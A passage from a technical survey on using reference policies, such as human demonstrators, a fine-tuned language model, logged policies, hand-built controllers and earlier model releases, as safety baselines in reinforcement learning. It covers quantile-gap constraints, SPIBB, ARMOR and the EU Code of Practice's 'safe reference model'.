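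*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also compares whole distributions. Its tests included simple navigation, robot control and recordings of mouse behavior with dopamine measurements, and its method matched the experts better than several methods that learn from recorded data. The demonstrators were not human, so the tests show that the approach does not need people but provide little evidence about human references.

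### What a human reference can justify

The best argument for a human reference is that demonstrations reveal trade-offs nobody has written down. In the cursor task, people's movements showed how they balanced speed against distance from the target. A developer with a hand-built cost function would have to guess that balance.

The evidence that outperforming people makes a policy acceptable to them is weaker. The experiments measure costs, not whether the demonstrators would accept the policy. Inferring acceptance from costs also assumes that people find all their own attempts acceptable, but a player who crashes the lander was presumably trying to land it. A developer could ask demonstrators to mark the attempts they consider good enough and use only those as the reference.

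Mixed skill among demonstrators causes less trouble in training than in evaluation. Weak demonstrations have little effect on subdominance during training, but they all count toward the superhuman percentage. Adding seven careless drivers to the example would let the compromise policy beat eight of ten drivers instead of one of three, without driving any better. Reporting the percentage separately for the most skilled demonstrators would reveal this, although results from a small group may be due to luck.

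The experiments may also be too narrow. The spacecraft in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* always starts with the same force above the same terrain, so a policy could beat the players there but crash on different terrain. The cursor study excluded people with motor impairments, who might prefer a different balance of speed and precision. The bounds on new demonstrations do not cover such changes in the task or the population.

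The most serious safety objection is that all the demonstrators may share a fault. If all three drivers pass too close to cyclists and the developer doesn't record that distance, a policy can beat every driver on every recorded feature and pass even closer. Recording the distance would prevent the policy from passing closer than the drivers, but would still let it pass as close as they do. Collecting more demonstrations from people with the same habit would not help. The developer needs a limit that does not depend on the demonstrators, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, even where human crash rates provide a broader comparison.

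## Experiments with the learner's own starting policy as the reference

A language model already has a policy when reinforcement learning begins, so developers can use it as the reference without recruiting demonstrators. Chittepu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this approach in March 2026. They trained a model to be helpful while constraining its distribution of harm relative to that of its supervised fine-tuned version. Other studies from 2026 replace the reference during training or require performance partway between that of the reference and that of the best available policy.

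### The quantile gap and the training loop

Let Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) be the costs at quantile q for the fine-tuned model and the learned model. Chittepu and colleagues measure the learned model's gain as

G = ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq,

where the weights w(q) average 1. Their constraint is G ≥ 10. With equal weights, G is the average of the favorable gaps. Larger weights at high q make the constraint depend more on the most harmful responses.

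Training repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt. A reward model scores their helpfulness and a cost model scores their harm.
2. The algorithm sorts the costs and compares their quantiles with the fine-tuned model's to estimate G.
3. It makes responses with high total scores more likely. The total is the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, plus a bonus for low cost multiplied by λ.
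4. It raises λ if G is below 10 and lowers λ if G is above 10.

The bonus in step 3 comes from the slope of G. A response gets some bonus for each quantile where the learned model does better than the reference, if the response's cost is no higher than the learned model's value at that quantile. Responses with the lowest cost therefore get the largest bonus.

G also equals the smallest average of max(0, y − x) over all ways of pairing each reference cost y with a learned cost x. Chittepu and colleagues blur this pairing slightly, because an exact pairing can change abruptly when one cost changes by a tiny amount, which makes training unstable.

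### Results against the fine-tuned model

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and used the result as the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of paired responses labeled separately for which is more helpful and which is more harmful.

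The experiments compared the method with Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), an earlier method that maximizes reward subject to a limit on average cost. The fine-tuned model's average cost was about 0, so the limit was set at −10, which meant that both methods aimed for an improvement of 10 units.

Seven variants of the new method each weighted the cost quantiles differently. One weighted all quantiles equally, one concentrated on costs near the 90th percentile, and one counted only the worst 10 percent of responses. The other four raised the weight smoothly toward the most harmful responses. The table gives the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. Each figure is a mean over three random seeds, with the standard deviation shown if it rounds to at least 1 point.

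| Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (reference) | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Equal weights | 92 ± 5% |
| Near the 90th percentile | 88 ± 10% |
| Worst 10 percent | 97% |
| Linear weights | 94 ± 3% |
| Power weights | 96 ± 1% |
| Exponential weights | 96 ± 1% |
| Wang weights (from insurance pricing) | 96% |

All seven variants were much safer than the reference, and five produced a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The safest variant, the 90th-percentile variant and the linear variant were somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF, as the reward model scored each one's responses above Safe RLHF's less than half the time. The other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

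A model could dominate this reference and still give unsafe responses 45 percent of the time. Dominance alone therefore does not explain the much lower rates in the table, which the margin and the rest of the training produced.

Safe RLHF and the new method also differ in more than the constraint. Safe RLHF trains an additional network, called a critic, to estimate future scores, whereas the new method compares two responses to each prompt. This may account for some of the difference in their results. Running Safe RLHF's average-cost limit with the new method's optimizer would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the optimizer.

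### The same models against a stronger reference

Chittepu and colleagues also compared the trained models with Safe RLHF, which shows how much the result depends on the reference. Their net cost advantage adds the gaps at quantiles where the learned model is better and subtracts those where it is worse. With equal weights, this is proportional to the difference in average cost. Because they did not normalize the weights in this evaluation, the figures below are not comparable with the training margin of 10.

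| Model | Net advantage over fine-tuned model | Net advantage over Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +147.1 ± 12.4 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| Near the 90th percentile | +73.1 ± 46.5 | −66.1 ± 46.7 |
| Worst 10 percent | +126.8 ± 1.7 | −12.5 ± 2.8 |
| Linear weights | +131.2 ± 11.2 | −7.3 ± 7.6 |
| Power weights | +135.9 ± 5.5 | −3.5 ± 6.3 |
| Exponential weights | +147.9 ± 9.8 | +8.2 ± 11.0 |
| Wang weights | +144.6 ± 1.6 | +5.7 ± 5.0 |
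| Safe RLHF | +138.5 ± 2.5 | |

Every variant has a large advantage over the fine-tuned model, but the equal-weight variant's advantage over Safe RLHF is smaller than its standard deviation across seeds. Four variants have a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so they cannot have first-order or second-order dominance over it.

The equal-weight variant's similarity to Safe RLHF is expected, because the two methods impose the same constraint when the learned model is at least as good as the reference at every quantile. In that case, G with equal weights is the improvement in average cost.

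The variant trained on the worst 10 percent had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but it had an advantage of 56.6 ± 10.4 when the researchers compared the two using the variant's own weights. Its most harmful responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, which the average does not show, but it did worse elsewhere. It therefore does not dominate Safe RLHF, though a developer whose main concern is severe harm might prefer it.

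The researchers then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that request harmful content. They had not used it to train or select any model. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which of two responses to each prompt was less harmful. The table shows wins and losses as percentages; the rest were ties.

| Model | Against fine-tuned model, wins / losses | Against Safe RLHF, wins / losses |
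|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 67 / 25 | 38 / 40 |
| Near the 90th percentile | 77 / 13 | 40 / 32 |
| Worst 10 percent | 73 / 11 | 29 / 25 |
| Linear weights | 75 / 12 | 34 / 29 |
| Power weights | 71 / 14 | 30 / 21 |
| Exponential weights | 75 / 13 | 28 / 20 |
| Wang weights | 67 / 19 | 25 / 26 |
| Safe RLHF | 68 / 12 | |

Again, every model easily beats the fine-tuned model, but the results against Safe RLHF are close. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that emphasizing the most harmful responses makes a model more robust to unfamiliar prompts. The power and exponential variants support this best because their leads exceed the variation between seeds. The Wang variant also emphasizes harmful responses but has no lead. The 90th-percentile variant had the lowest safe share on BeaverTails but the highest win rate against both references on HarmBench, so neither test can replace the other.

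### A large gain with a worse tail

The constraint G ≥ 10 requires a total gain but does not require dominance. For example, the reference could have four equally likely costs of 0, 10, 20 and 30, while the learned model has costs of 0, 0, 0 and 50.

| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cost | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Learned cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
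| Favorable gap (counts toward G) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Unfavorable gap (ignored) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

G is 7.5 with equal weights, although the worst cost has risen from 30 to 50. Doubling every cost would raise G to 15, and the learned model would then satisfy a margin of 10. Raising the highest learned cost from 50 to 1,000 would leave G at 7.5 but raise the learned model's average cost to 250.

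The training bonus has the same gap. In the example, a response with a cost of 0 earns a bonus and a response with a cost of 50 earns none, so training still makes the latter rarer. But a response with a cost of 20 also earns none, so apart from the slight blurring, the constraint does not favor it over the response with a cost of 50.

The improvement in average cost equals G minus the average unfavorable gap, here 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Chittepu and colleagues call unfavorable gaps reverse violations and expect them to fade during training. However, they report only the net of favorable and unfavorable gaps, so readers cannot check whether any variant dominated the fine-tuned model.

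A more reliable way to catch this case is to keep the margin on G and add a second constraint that limits the average unfavorable gap. A limit of zero would require first-order dominance. Putting all the weight on the worst quarter of responses would also catch this case, because the learned model is worse there and G would be 0, but it would accept a model whose responses always cost 20. That model's average cost is 5 higher than the reference's, yet it satisfies the margin because its worst cost is 10 lower.

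### Comparing each candidate with the current policy

In *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026) score a candidate by its worst gap instead of its total gain. Their reference is the incumbent, the policy that training has reached so far. In the example above, the learned model is 25 percentage points more likely than the reference to exceed any cost threshold from 30 up to 50. A test of the worst gap would therefore reject it, however large its gains at lower thresholds.

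Their method handles policies with several returns at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For two returns, the first-order version compares

P(X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t)

for the candidate and the incumbent at every pair of thresholds s and t. This is the chance that both returns are low together, which separate tests can miss. Suppose two models are each helpful half the time and harmless half the time. The first is either both or neither, and the second is always exactly one of the two. Separate dominance tests cannot distinguish these models, but the joint comparison favors the second because it is never unhelpful and harmful at once. Some developers would disagree, since the second model never gives a response that is both helpful and harmless.

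Kaya and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, their algorithm reaches a policy that no other available policy can improve on by more than ε. That policy may not be the best one or safe enough to use.

Cen and colleagues, whose earlier method updates the reference in a similar way for a single return, explain why such a comparison needs a limited range of thresholds. At any threshold below the lowest return of both policies, each has zero chance of a lower return, so the gap between their chances is zero. If the test included those thresholds, no candidate could be better by ε at all of them, and training would stop at once. Cen and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε may take four times as many steps.

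Farajzadeh and colleagues keep the initial policy as the reference. Their method moves probability between paths only if no ranker objects. If one ranker ranks three paths a, b, c from best to worst and another ranks them b, a, c, the method can move probability from c to a or b, but not between a and b. These steps only reweight paths that the initial policy already produces, so the method can't add a good path that the initial policy never takes.

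In the robot experiment, using the initial policy as the reference preserved its variety. The new policy sometimes crossed the gray regions that one ranker disliked, sometimes avoided them, and sometimes took a route in between. Training on a weighted sum of the rankers' true rewards produced only one kind of path.

The experiment also shows why win rates like those on HarmBench are poor evidence of dominance. Besides comparing the two sorted sets of paths, the researchers measured how often a random path from the new policy beat a random path from the initial one.

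| Method | Random pairs won, ranker 1 | Sorted pairs won, ranker 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Dominance method | 69.2% | 100% |

Only the dominance method produced a policy that was ahead at every position. The weighted-sum policy failed this dominance test, but a developer choosing by win rate would have picked it because it won more of the random pairs.

### Setting the bar between the reference and the best policy

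A fixed margin of 10 may be trivial for one model and impossible for another. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, scale the requirement to what is achievable. They maximize safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness. This minimum is 70 percent of the way from the reference's score to that of a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the higher estimated helpfulness. The greedy policy exceeds the minimum, so the requirement can be met. The study constrains only average helpfulness, not its distribution.

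The experiment used about 74,000 training and 7,000 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two responses per prompt. The learned policy chose between the two responses instead of writing its own. The reference policy chose at random, with a higher probability of choosing the response to which the language model Alpaca-7B assigned a higher likelihood.

On the training examples, the reference's average helpfulness was −0.887 and the greedy policy's was about −0.545, which put the helpfulness threshold at −0.647. The learned policy scored −0.648, just below the threshold, and raised the safety score from −1.900 to −1.603. On the test examples, it scored −0.629 for helpfulness, above the threshold, and −1.604 for safety.

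Latham and Moharrami caution that the bar is a share of the estimated improvement available in the data, not an independently justified minimum. They used the same estimated scores to set the bar and to judge the result. One version of their algorithm has a theoretical guarantee that gives some protection against errors in the estimates, because it raises the bar by the largest likely error. The experiment used a simpler procedure without that guarantee.

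One reason to use a reference policy is that people's choices between two responses to a prompt reveal how much better one is than the other, but not how good either is in absolute terms. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave those choices unchanged, but it could change whether a policy reaches a fixed minimum average score. It would not change whether the policy beats the reference's average by a required margin, because both averages rise by the same amount.

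That advantage does not fully extend to dominance, because adding a constant to every cost on one prompt can change whether the learned model dominates. Suppose the reference has costs of 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, and the learned model has costs of 5 and 0. The sorted costs are 0 and 10 for the reference and 0 and 5 for the learned model, so the learned model dominates. If we add 10 to every cost on the first prompt, the reference has costs of 10 and 10 and the learned model has 15 and 0. The learned model no longer dominates, although its average is still 2.5 lower. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons, which leave such constants arbitrary, so their quantile gaps may depend on them. Labels that rate each response on a fixed scale would help to determine the constants.

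### When the reference prefers the wrong answers

The fine-tuned model is also the usual reference in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this reference ranks the answers in the wrong order. The reference there limits how far training moves the model, and the paper compares probabilities of answers rather than distributions of harm. But the failure it describes can affect any requirement to improve on a reference.

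For each pair of answers, let

δ = log π(preferred answer) − log π(rejected answer),

where π gives a model's probability of writing each answer. A model ranks the pair correctly if its δ is positive. In standard RLHF, the optimal policy satisfies

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where Δr is the difference in reward between the answers and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If the reference's error is larger than Δr/β, the optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly. For example, suppose the reference is 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer, so that δ_ref is about −3. If Δr/β is 1, δ* is about −2, and the optimal policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer.

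DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(β(δ − δ_ref)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This loss falls whenever δ rises, even if δ is still negative, so a model can improve on the reference for every pair the reference gets wrong and still get all of them wrong.

DPO's loss keeps falling as δ grows, so in principle further training would correct the order. But the training signal is proportional to σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as δ rises above δ_ref. If β is 0.1 and δ_ref is −47, the signal has fallen to about 0.009 by the time δ reaches zero. Yang and colleagues found that δ got stuck just below zero for many such pairs.

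With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would rank 45.5 percent of the training pairs incorrectly. The average correction Δr/β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied how tightly the reference limits a model's movement and separately tested stronger references. They found that two other fine-tuned models ranked only about 44 percent of pairs correctly.

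Yang and colleagues also made the reference worse on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs with either DPO or their own method, which adds a margin so that a small improvement over a bad reference is not enough. The last two columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model.

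| Data used to worsen the reference | Pairs the optimal policy ranks wrongly | DPO win rate | Win rate with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The added margin helped at every level, but it did not fully make up for the worse reference. With the original reference and the same judge, the method's win rate was 34.0 percent. The experiment does not isolate the reference's effect, because training also started from the worsened model. Starting from the original model and using the worsened one only as the reference would isolate that effect.

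Yang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, correcting the reference directly. They replaced δ_ref with zero wherever it was negative, so that training treated the reference as having no preference between answers it had ranked wrongly. With the original Llama model, this gave a win rate of 23.9 percent, about 10 points below the method that requires the learned policy to beat the reference by an added margin.

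## Experiments with logged policies and hand-built controllers as the reference

A hospital or call center may have years of records from a policy already in use but be unable to let a learner experiment on patients or callers. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. The natural reference is the logged policy, which produced the records. The guarantees in this field concern expected return, not dominance, so a policy can satisfy them with a higher average return even if its bad episodes are worse than the logged policy's.

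### Copying the logged policy where data are scarce

An offline learner cannot try an action to check its value. If the records contain an action only once or twice and it happened to turn out well, an ordinary algorithm overestimates the action and then chooses it every time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, prevent this by copying the logged policy wherever the data are thin. (This field calls the reference the baseline.) Their method, SPIBB, has four steps:

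1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. If an action appears fewer than N times, give it the same probability as the logged policy does.
3. Give the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose the logged policy chooses among four actions with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and only the first two have enough data. The new policy keeps the last two at 20 and 10 percent and gives the other 70 percent to whichever of the first two looks better.

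With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the logged policy's by at most

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2SA·2^S/δ)) − Ĝ.

Here V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor (the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Ĝ is the estimated improvement. A higher N shrinks the first term but also forces more copying, which reduces Ĝ.

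The bound is very loose. The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With δ = 0.05, the first term falls to 0.1 only when N reaches about 33 million. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, so the safety that Laroche and colleagues observed is an empirical result that does not follow from the bound. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that a binary search can find the threshold for a chosen ζ and δ. However, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the amount of data needed as substantial.

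*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead tests the improvement before adopting it. The learner abstains on uncertain cases and leaves them to the reference, and the developer deploys the combination only if a lower confidence bound shows a gain over the reference. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the reference at most 5 percent of the time.

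### Weak and strong logged policies

In the grid experiment, the logged policy had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average result over all training runs and over the worst 1 percent. The average over the worst runs shows how reliably training produces a good policy, but it doesn't measure how any one policy performs in its worst episodes.

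Ordinary offline learning beat the logged policy on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets. A variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it outperformed the logged policy even in the worst 1 percent of runs. This variant has no proof of safety, but in these experiments it was safer than the version of SPIBB that has one.

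The researchers then generated random problems with 50 states and varied the logged policy's quality from random behavior (0 percent) to optimal behavior (100 percent). Copying the logged policy helped most when that policy was already good. At 10 percent, the logged policy was so easy to beat that ordinary learning was safe and had one of the best average performances, while SPIBB copied too much when there was little data. At 90 percent, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs, apart from the small losses that the theory allows.

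SPIBB's theory assumes that the reference policy collected the data. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes and a threshold of 10 or less.

### Estimating an unknown logged policy

Records of human decisions show which action someone took but not how likely they were to take another. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) therefore estimates the logged policy from the frequency of each action in each state. This adds a second error term to ζ, and the new term shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows.

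No choice of N reduces the second term. If one did, a developer could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and guarantee that the learned policy would do about as well as the optimal one.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated helicopter, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The logged policy's average return was 2.27. In the table, "clone" means a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. Soft-SPIBB is a version that limits the total departure from the reference in each state and counts departures more heavily where data are scarce.

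| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Runs better than logged policy | Average return, 10,000 steps | Runs better than logged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, logged policy known | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| SPIBB, clone | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Soft-SPIBB, logged policy known | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, clone | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Clone alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3% |
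| Ordinary deep learning method | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 8% |

With 10,000 steps of data, having to estimate the logged policy made little difference to how often SPIBB improved on it, but with 3,000 steps the difference was large.

The clone performed much worse than the policy it imitated, which matters if the clone is also the reference that a learned policy must beat. A learned policy with an average return of 1.6 would beat the clone trained on 3,000 steps but fall well short of the logged policy. Farajzadeh and colleagues used a cloned reference in their robot experiment, so their results may have the same weakness. For the final test, a developer can use the returns in the logs, which come from the original policy.

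### ARMOR and references that did not collect the data

Sometimes the policy a developer wants to improve is different from the one that collected the data. A robotics team may have a working controller for one task and recordings of robots doing others. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for this case called ARMOR, which accepts any reference. It solves

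max over π in Π of min over M in 𝓜 of [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)].

Π is the set of policies the learner can represent. Each M is a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and the reward, and 𝓜 contains every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. J_M(π) is the expected return of π if M is correct. The learner searches for the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference, across the models in 𝓜, is largest.

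A short proof shows that the result, π̂, is no worse than the reference:

1. The reference is in Π, and its advantage over itself is zero in every model.
2. π̂ has the highest worst-case advantage of any policy in Π, so its worst-case advantage is at least zero.
3. The true environment is one of the models in 𝓜, so the true advantage of π̂ is at least its worst-case advantage.

Steps 1 and 3 assume that the learner's network can represent the reference and that at least one candidate model matches the true environment. If either assumption fails, π̂ can be worse than the reference by an amount that depends on the mismatch.

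The proof extends to dominance if the average of u(return) replaces expected return and the minimum is also taken over every bounded non-decreasing function u. The reference's advantage over itself is still zero, so the solution first-order dominates the reference. However, u can be constant, so every dominating policy has a worst-case advantage of exactly zero, and the developer needs a second objective to choose among them. The paper's theorem and experiments cover only expected return.

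### Why the learner copies a poorly covered reference

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with five states in a row. The agent starts in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives a reward of 1, but the data come from a policy that always went left. The reference policy always goes right. The data don't show what happens on the right, so 𝓜 includes models where the right end is reachable and models where it is not. Without discounting, the advantages over the reference are as follows.

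| Policy | Right end reachable | Right end unreachable | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Go right, like the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ARMOR therefore goes right. A learner that maximized its worst-case return would go left, because the data guarantee a return of 0.1 there. In general, where data are missing, any departure from the reference does worse under some model that fits the data, so only copying the reference carries no risk of doing worse than it.

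This is useful when the reference is good, as it is here. But if going right caused an accident that the data never recorded, the learner would still copy the reference and go right. The proof would still hold, because the reference would cause the same accident.

Poor coverage also weakens a second guarantee, which compares π̂ with the best policy that the data support. The bound on that gap is proportional to (√C + √C_ref)/√n, where n is the amount of data. C grows as the best policy visits states that the data lack, and C_ref is the equivalent for the reference. If the reference collected the data, C_ref is 1. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that coverage of the reference is automatic in this case. When C is 1, the same bound requires about 30 times as much data if C_ref is 100 instead of 1.

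### Experiments with ARMOR

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 datasets from simulated walking robots and a robot hand. The reference was a clone of an expert, chosen so that it took actions missing from the data. The learner added a correction to the reference's action, because training it to imitate the reference on the wrong data sometimes gave very poor results.

ARMOR was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 datasets and strictly better on 5. "No worse" means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a weak criterion because noisy results overlap easily. The reference was also close to expert level, which left little room for improvement. On 12 of the datasets, the reference outperformed what ARMOR could learn from the data alone, so the main benefit there was avoiding a loss in performance.

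Another test used a deliberately bad hand-designed reference that chose either the smallest or the largest action at random. On one dataset from a hopping robot, this reference scored 1.3 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. ARMOR scored between 34 and 80, depending on a setting that controls its caution, although the guarantee ruled out only scores below 1.3.

A developer also cannot keep improving a policy by feeding ARMOR's output back in as the next reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when the output serves as its own reference, it is already a solution, so the worst-case advantage over it stays at zero. Updating the reference cannot guarantee further improvement without new data. They also warn that ARMOR's guarantee fails in practice if training does not get close to the least favorable model.

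### Hand-built controllers as the bar

Networking is a good field for testing learned controllers because it has many hand-built ones. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) tested three learned controllers: Pensieve (which picks video quality), Sage (which sets sending rates) and Park (which distributes jobs among servers). For each network scenario, the reference was the best performer among a set of hand-written rules. They then used a search program to look for realistic scenarios where the learned controller fell furthest behind this reference.

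It found scenarios in which the three controllers performed 43 to 64 percent worse than the best hand-written rule. In one, where a fast connection occasionally lost packets, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than that of BBR, a hand-built controller, although Sage does better on average. Retraining Sage on hard scenarios recovered only part of the loss and made Sage worse on normal traffic.

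These tests compare expected reward scenario by scenario, so they can reveal a failure that good results in other scenarios would hide in a pooled distribution. Using the best rule for each scenario as the reference is also a stricter test than using any single rule. However, the search selects bad cases, so the percentages do not measure how often such losses occur in use.

Hè and colleagues also turned the comparisons into simple rules that correct the learned controller only in risky states. One round of this reduced the gaps by 79 to 85 percent, which would cut a 50 percent loss to about 10 percent or less. Performance on normal traffic stayed the same or improved slightly.

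### Hand-built controllers as a fallback

Before release, the developer compares a reference controller's outcomes with the learned policy's. A fallback controller stays in the system and takes over from the learned policy during operation. It therefore needs a switching rule, and the outcomes that matter are those of the combined system.

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a learned policy with a fallback policy that provably reaches a goal, though inefficiently. The learned policy acts whenever its estimated future return exceeds the last stored estimate by a set amount. Because the estimate has a maximum, this can happen only a limited number of times. At other steps the learned policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, so eventually only the fallback acts.

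If that probability starts at 1 and falls by 1 percent per step, the learned policy supplies at least 43 percent of the actions on average in a 200-step episode, provided no region is reserved for the fallback. In four simulated tasks, including steering an underwater vehicle, the combination could perform well while reaching the goal at the highest possible observed rate. The method guarantees that the goal is eventually reached, but Malaniya and colleagues state that it does not prevent violations of safety limits on the way.

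Other switching rules depend on uncertainty. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for a power network hands control to a conventional optimizer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This resembles SPIBB, except that it switches during operation instead of training.

A combined system may fail to dominate its fallback even when the fallback is good. Suppose a hand-built controller always earns a return of 5 when it runs from the start. If the learned policy first steers into a difficult position, the controller may earn only 3 from there, and the combined system then does worse than the controller alone.

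*PA-SaR* (2026) added a shield to a learned policy for search-and-rescue robots. The shield replaced about 37 percent of the policy's proposed actions with backup commands, and the robots completed 30 percent of their missions. A second fallback, meant to ensure completion, raised this to 40 percent, but the backup then supplied about 65 percent of all commands. A conventional planner completed more missions than this combination, so the combination would fail if tested against that planner on mission completion.

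A safety mechanism can also replace one kind of failure with another. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested a filter that adjusts a robot's commands to respect physical limits. Without the filter, 79 percent of runs ended because a joint exceeded its limits. The filter greatly reduced these violations, but 42 to 53 percent of runs with it ended in falls, and the median run still lasted 10 to 11 seconds. When the filter could find no acceptable command, slowing the joints gave survival times similar to those from returning to the learned policy. A harm measure that counted only joint violations would show a large improvement despite the falls.

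### Controllers that are safe because they do little

Hand-built controllers often avoid harm by avoiding action. A delivery robot that stops whenever anyone is nearby rarely hits people, but it also delivers few parcels. Cautious learned policies can do the same. In the grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues, a method that optimized for the worst case learned to stay in the middle, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

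Such a controller is a poor reference if one score combines usefulness and harm. Its low usefulness lowers its score, so a learned policy could cause more harm than the controller and still dominate it by delivering more parcels. The natural response is to require dominance only on harm and maximize usefulness separately, as Chittepu and colleagues do with language models. The controller's inactivity then no longer lowers the safety standard.

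The reply works only if the controller does enough to cause some harm. If the controller never moves the robot, it has zero recorded harm in every episode, and standing still may be the only policy that passes. A developer can avoid this by first requiring the controller to complete a minimum share of tasks, and by counting the harm of inaction, such as the harm from a late rescue.

The unit of comparison also matters. Suppose the cautious robot makes 20 trips a day and the learned one makes 100, and each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. The two are equally safe per trip, but the learned robot has five times as many collisions per day. Comparing harm per trip is reasonable if people would otherwise make the extra 80 deliveries in a way that is at least as dangerous. If nobody would make them, the new policy adds collisions that would not have happened, and the daily comparison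 is the better test.

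## The previous version as reference in AI releases and medical approvals

Outside research, the usual reference is a version or product already in use. AI developers report how a new model compares with earlier ones, and medical regulators approve some drugs and devices by comparing them with existing ones. These comparisons usually test whether the new version or product is no worse on a few measures, such as the rate of unsafe responses or deaths. They seldom test for full dominance, so they can miss a change in how severe the failures are.

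### The safe reference model in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. Its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 defines both terms.

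A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
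3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. Its developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. Small increases that do not materially raise the risk are allowed.
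3. There are no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

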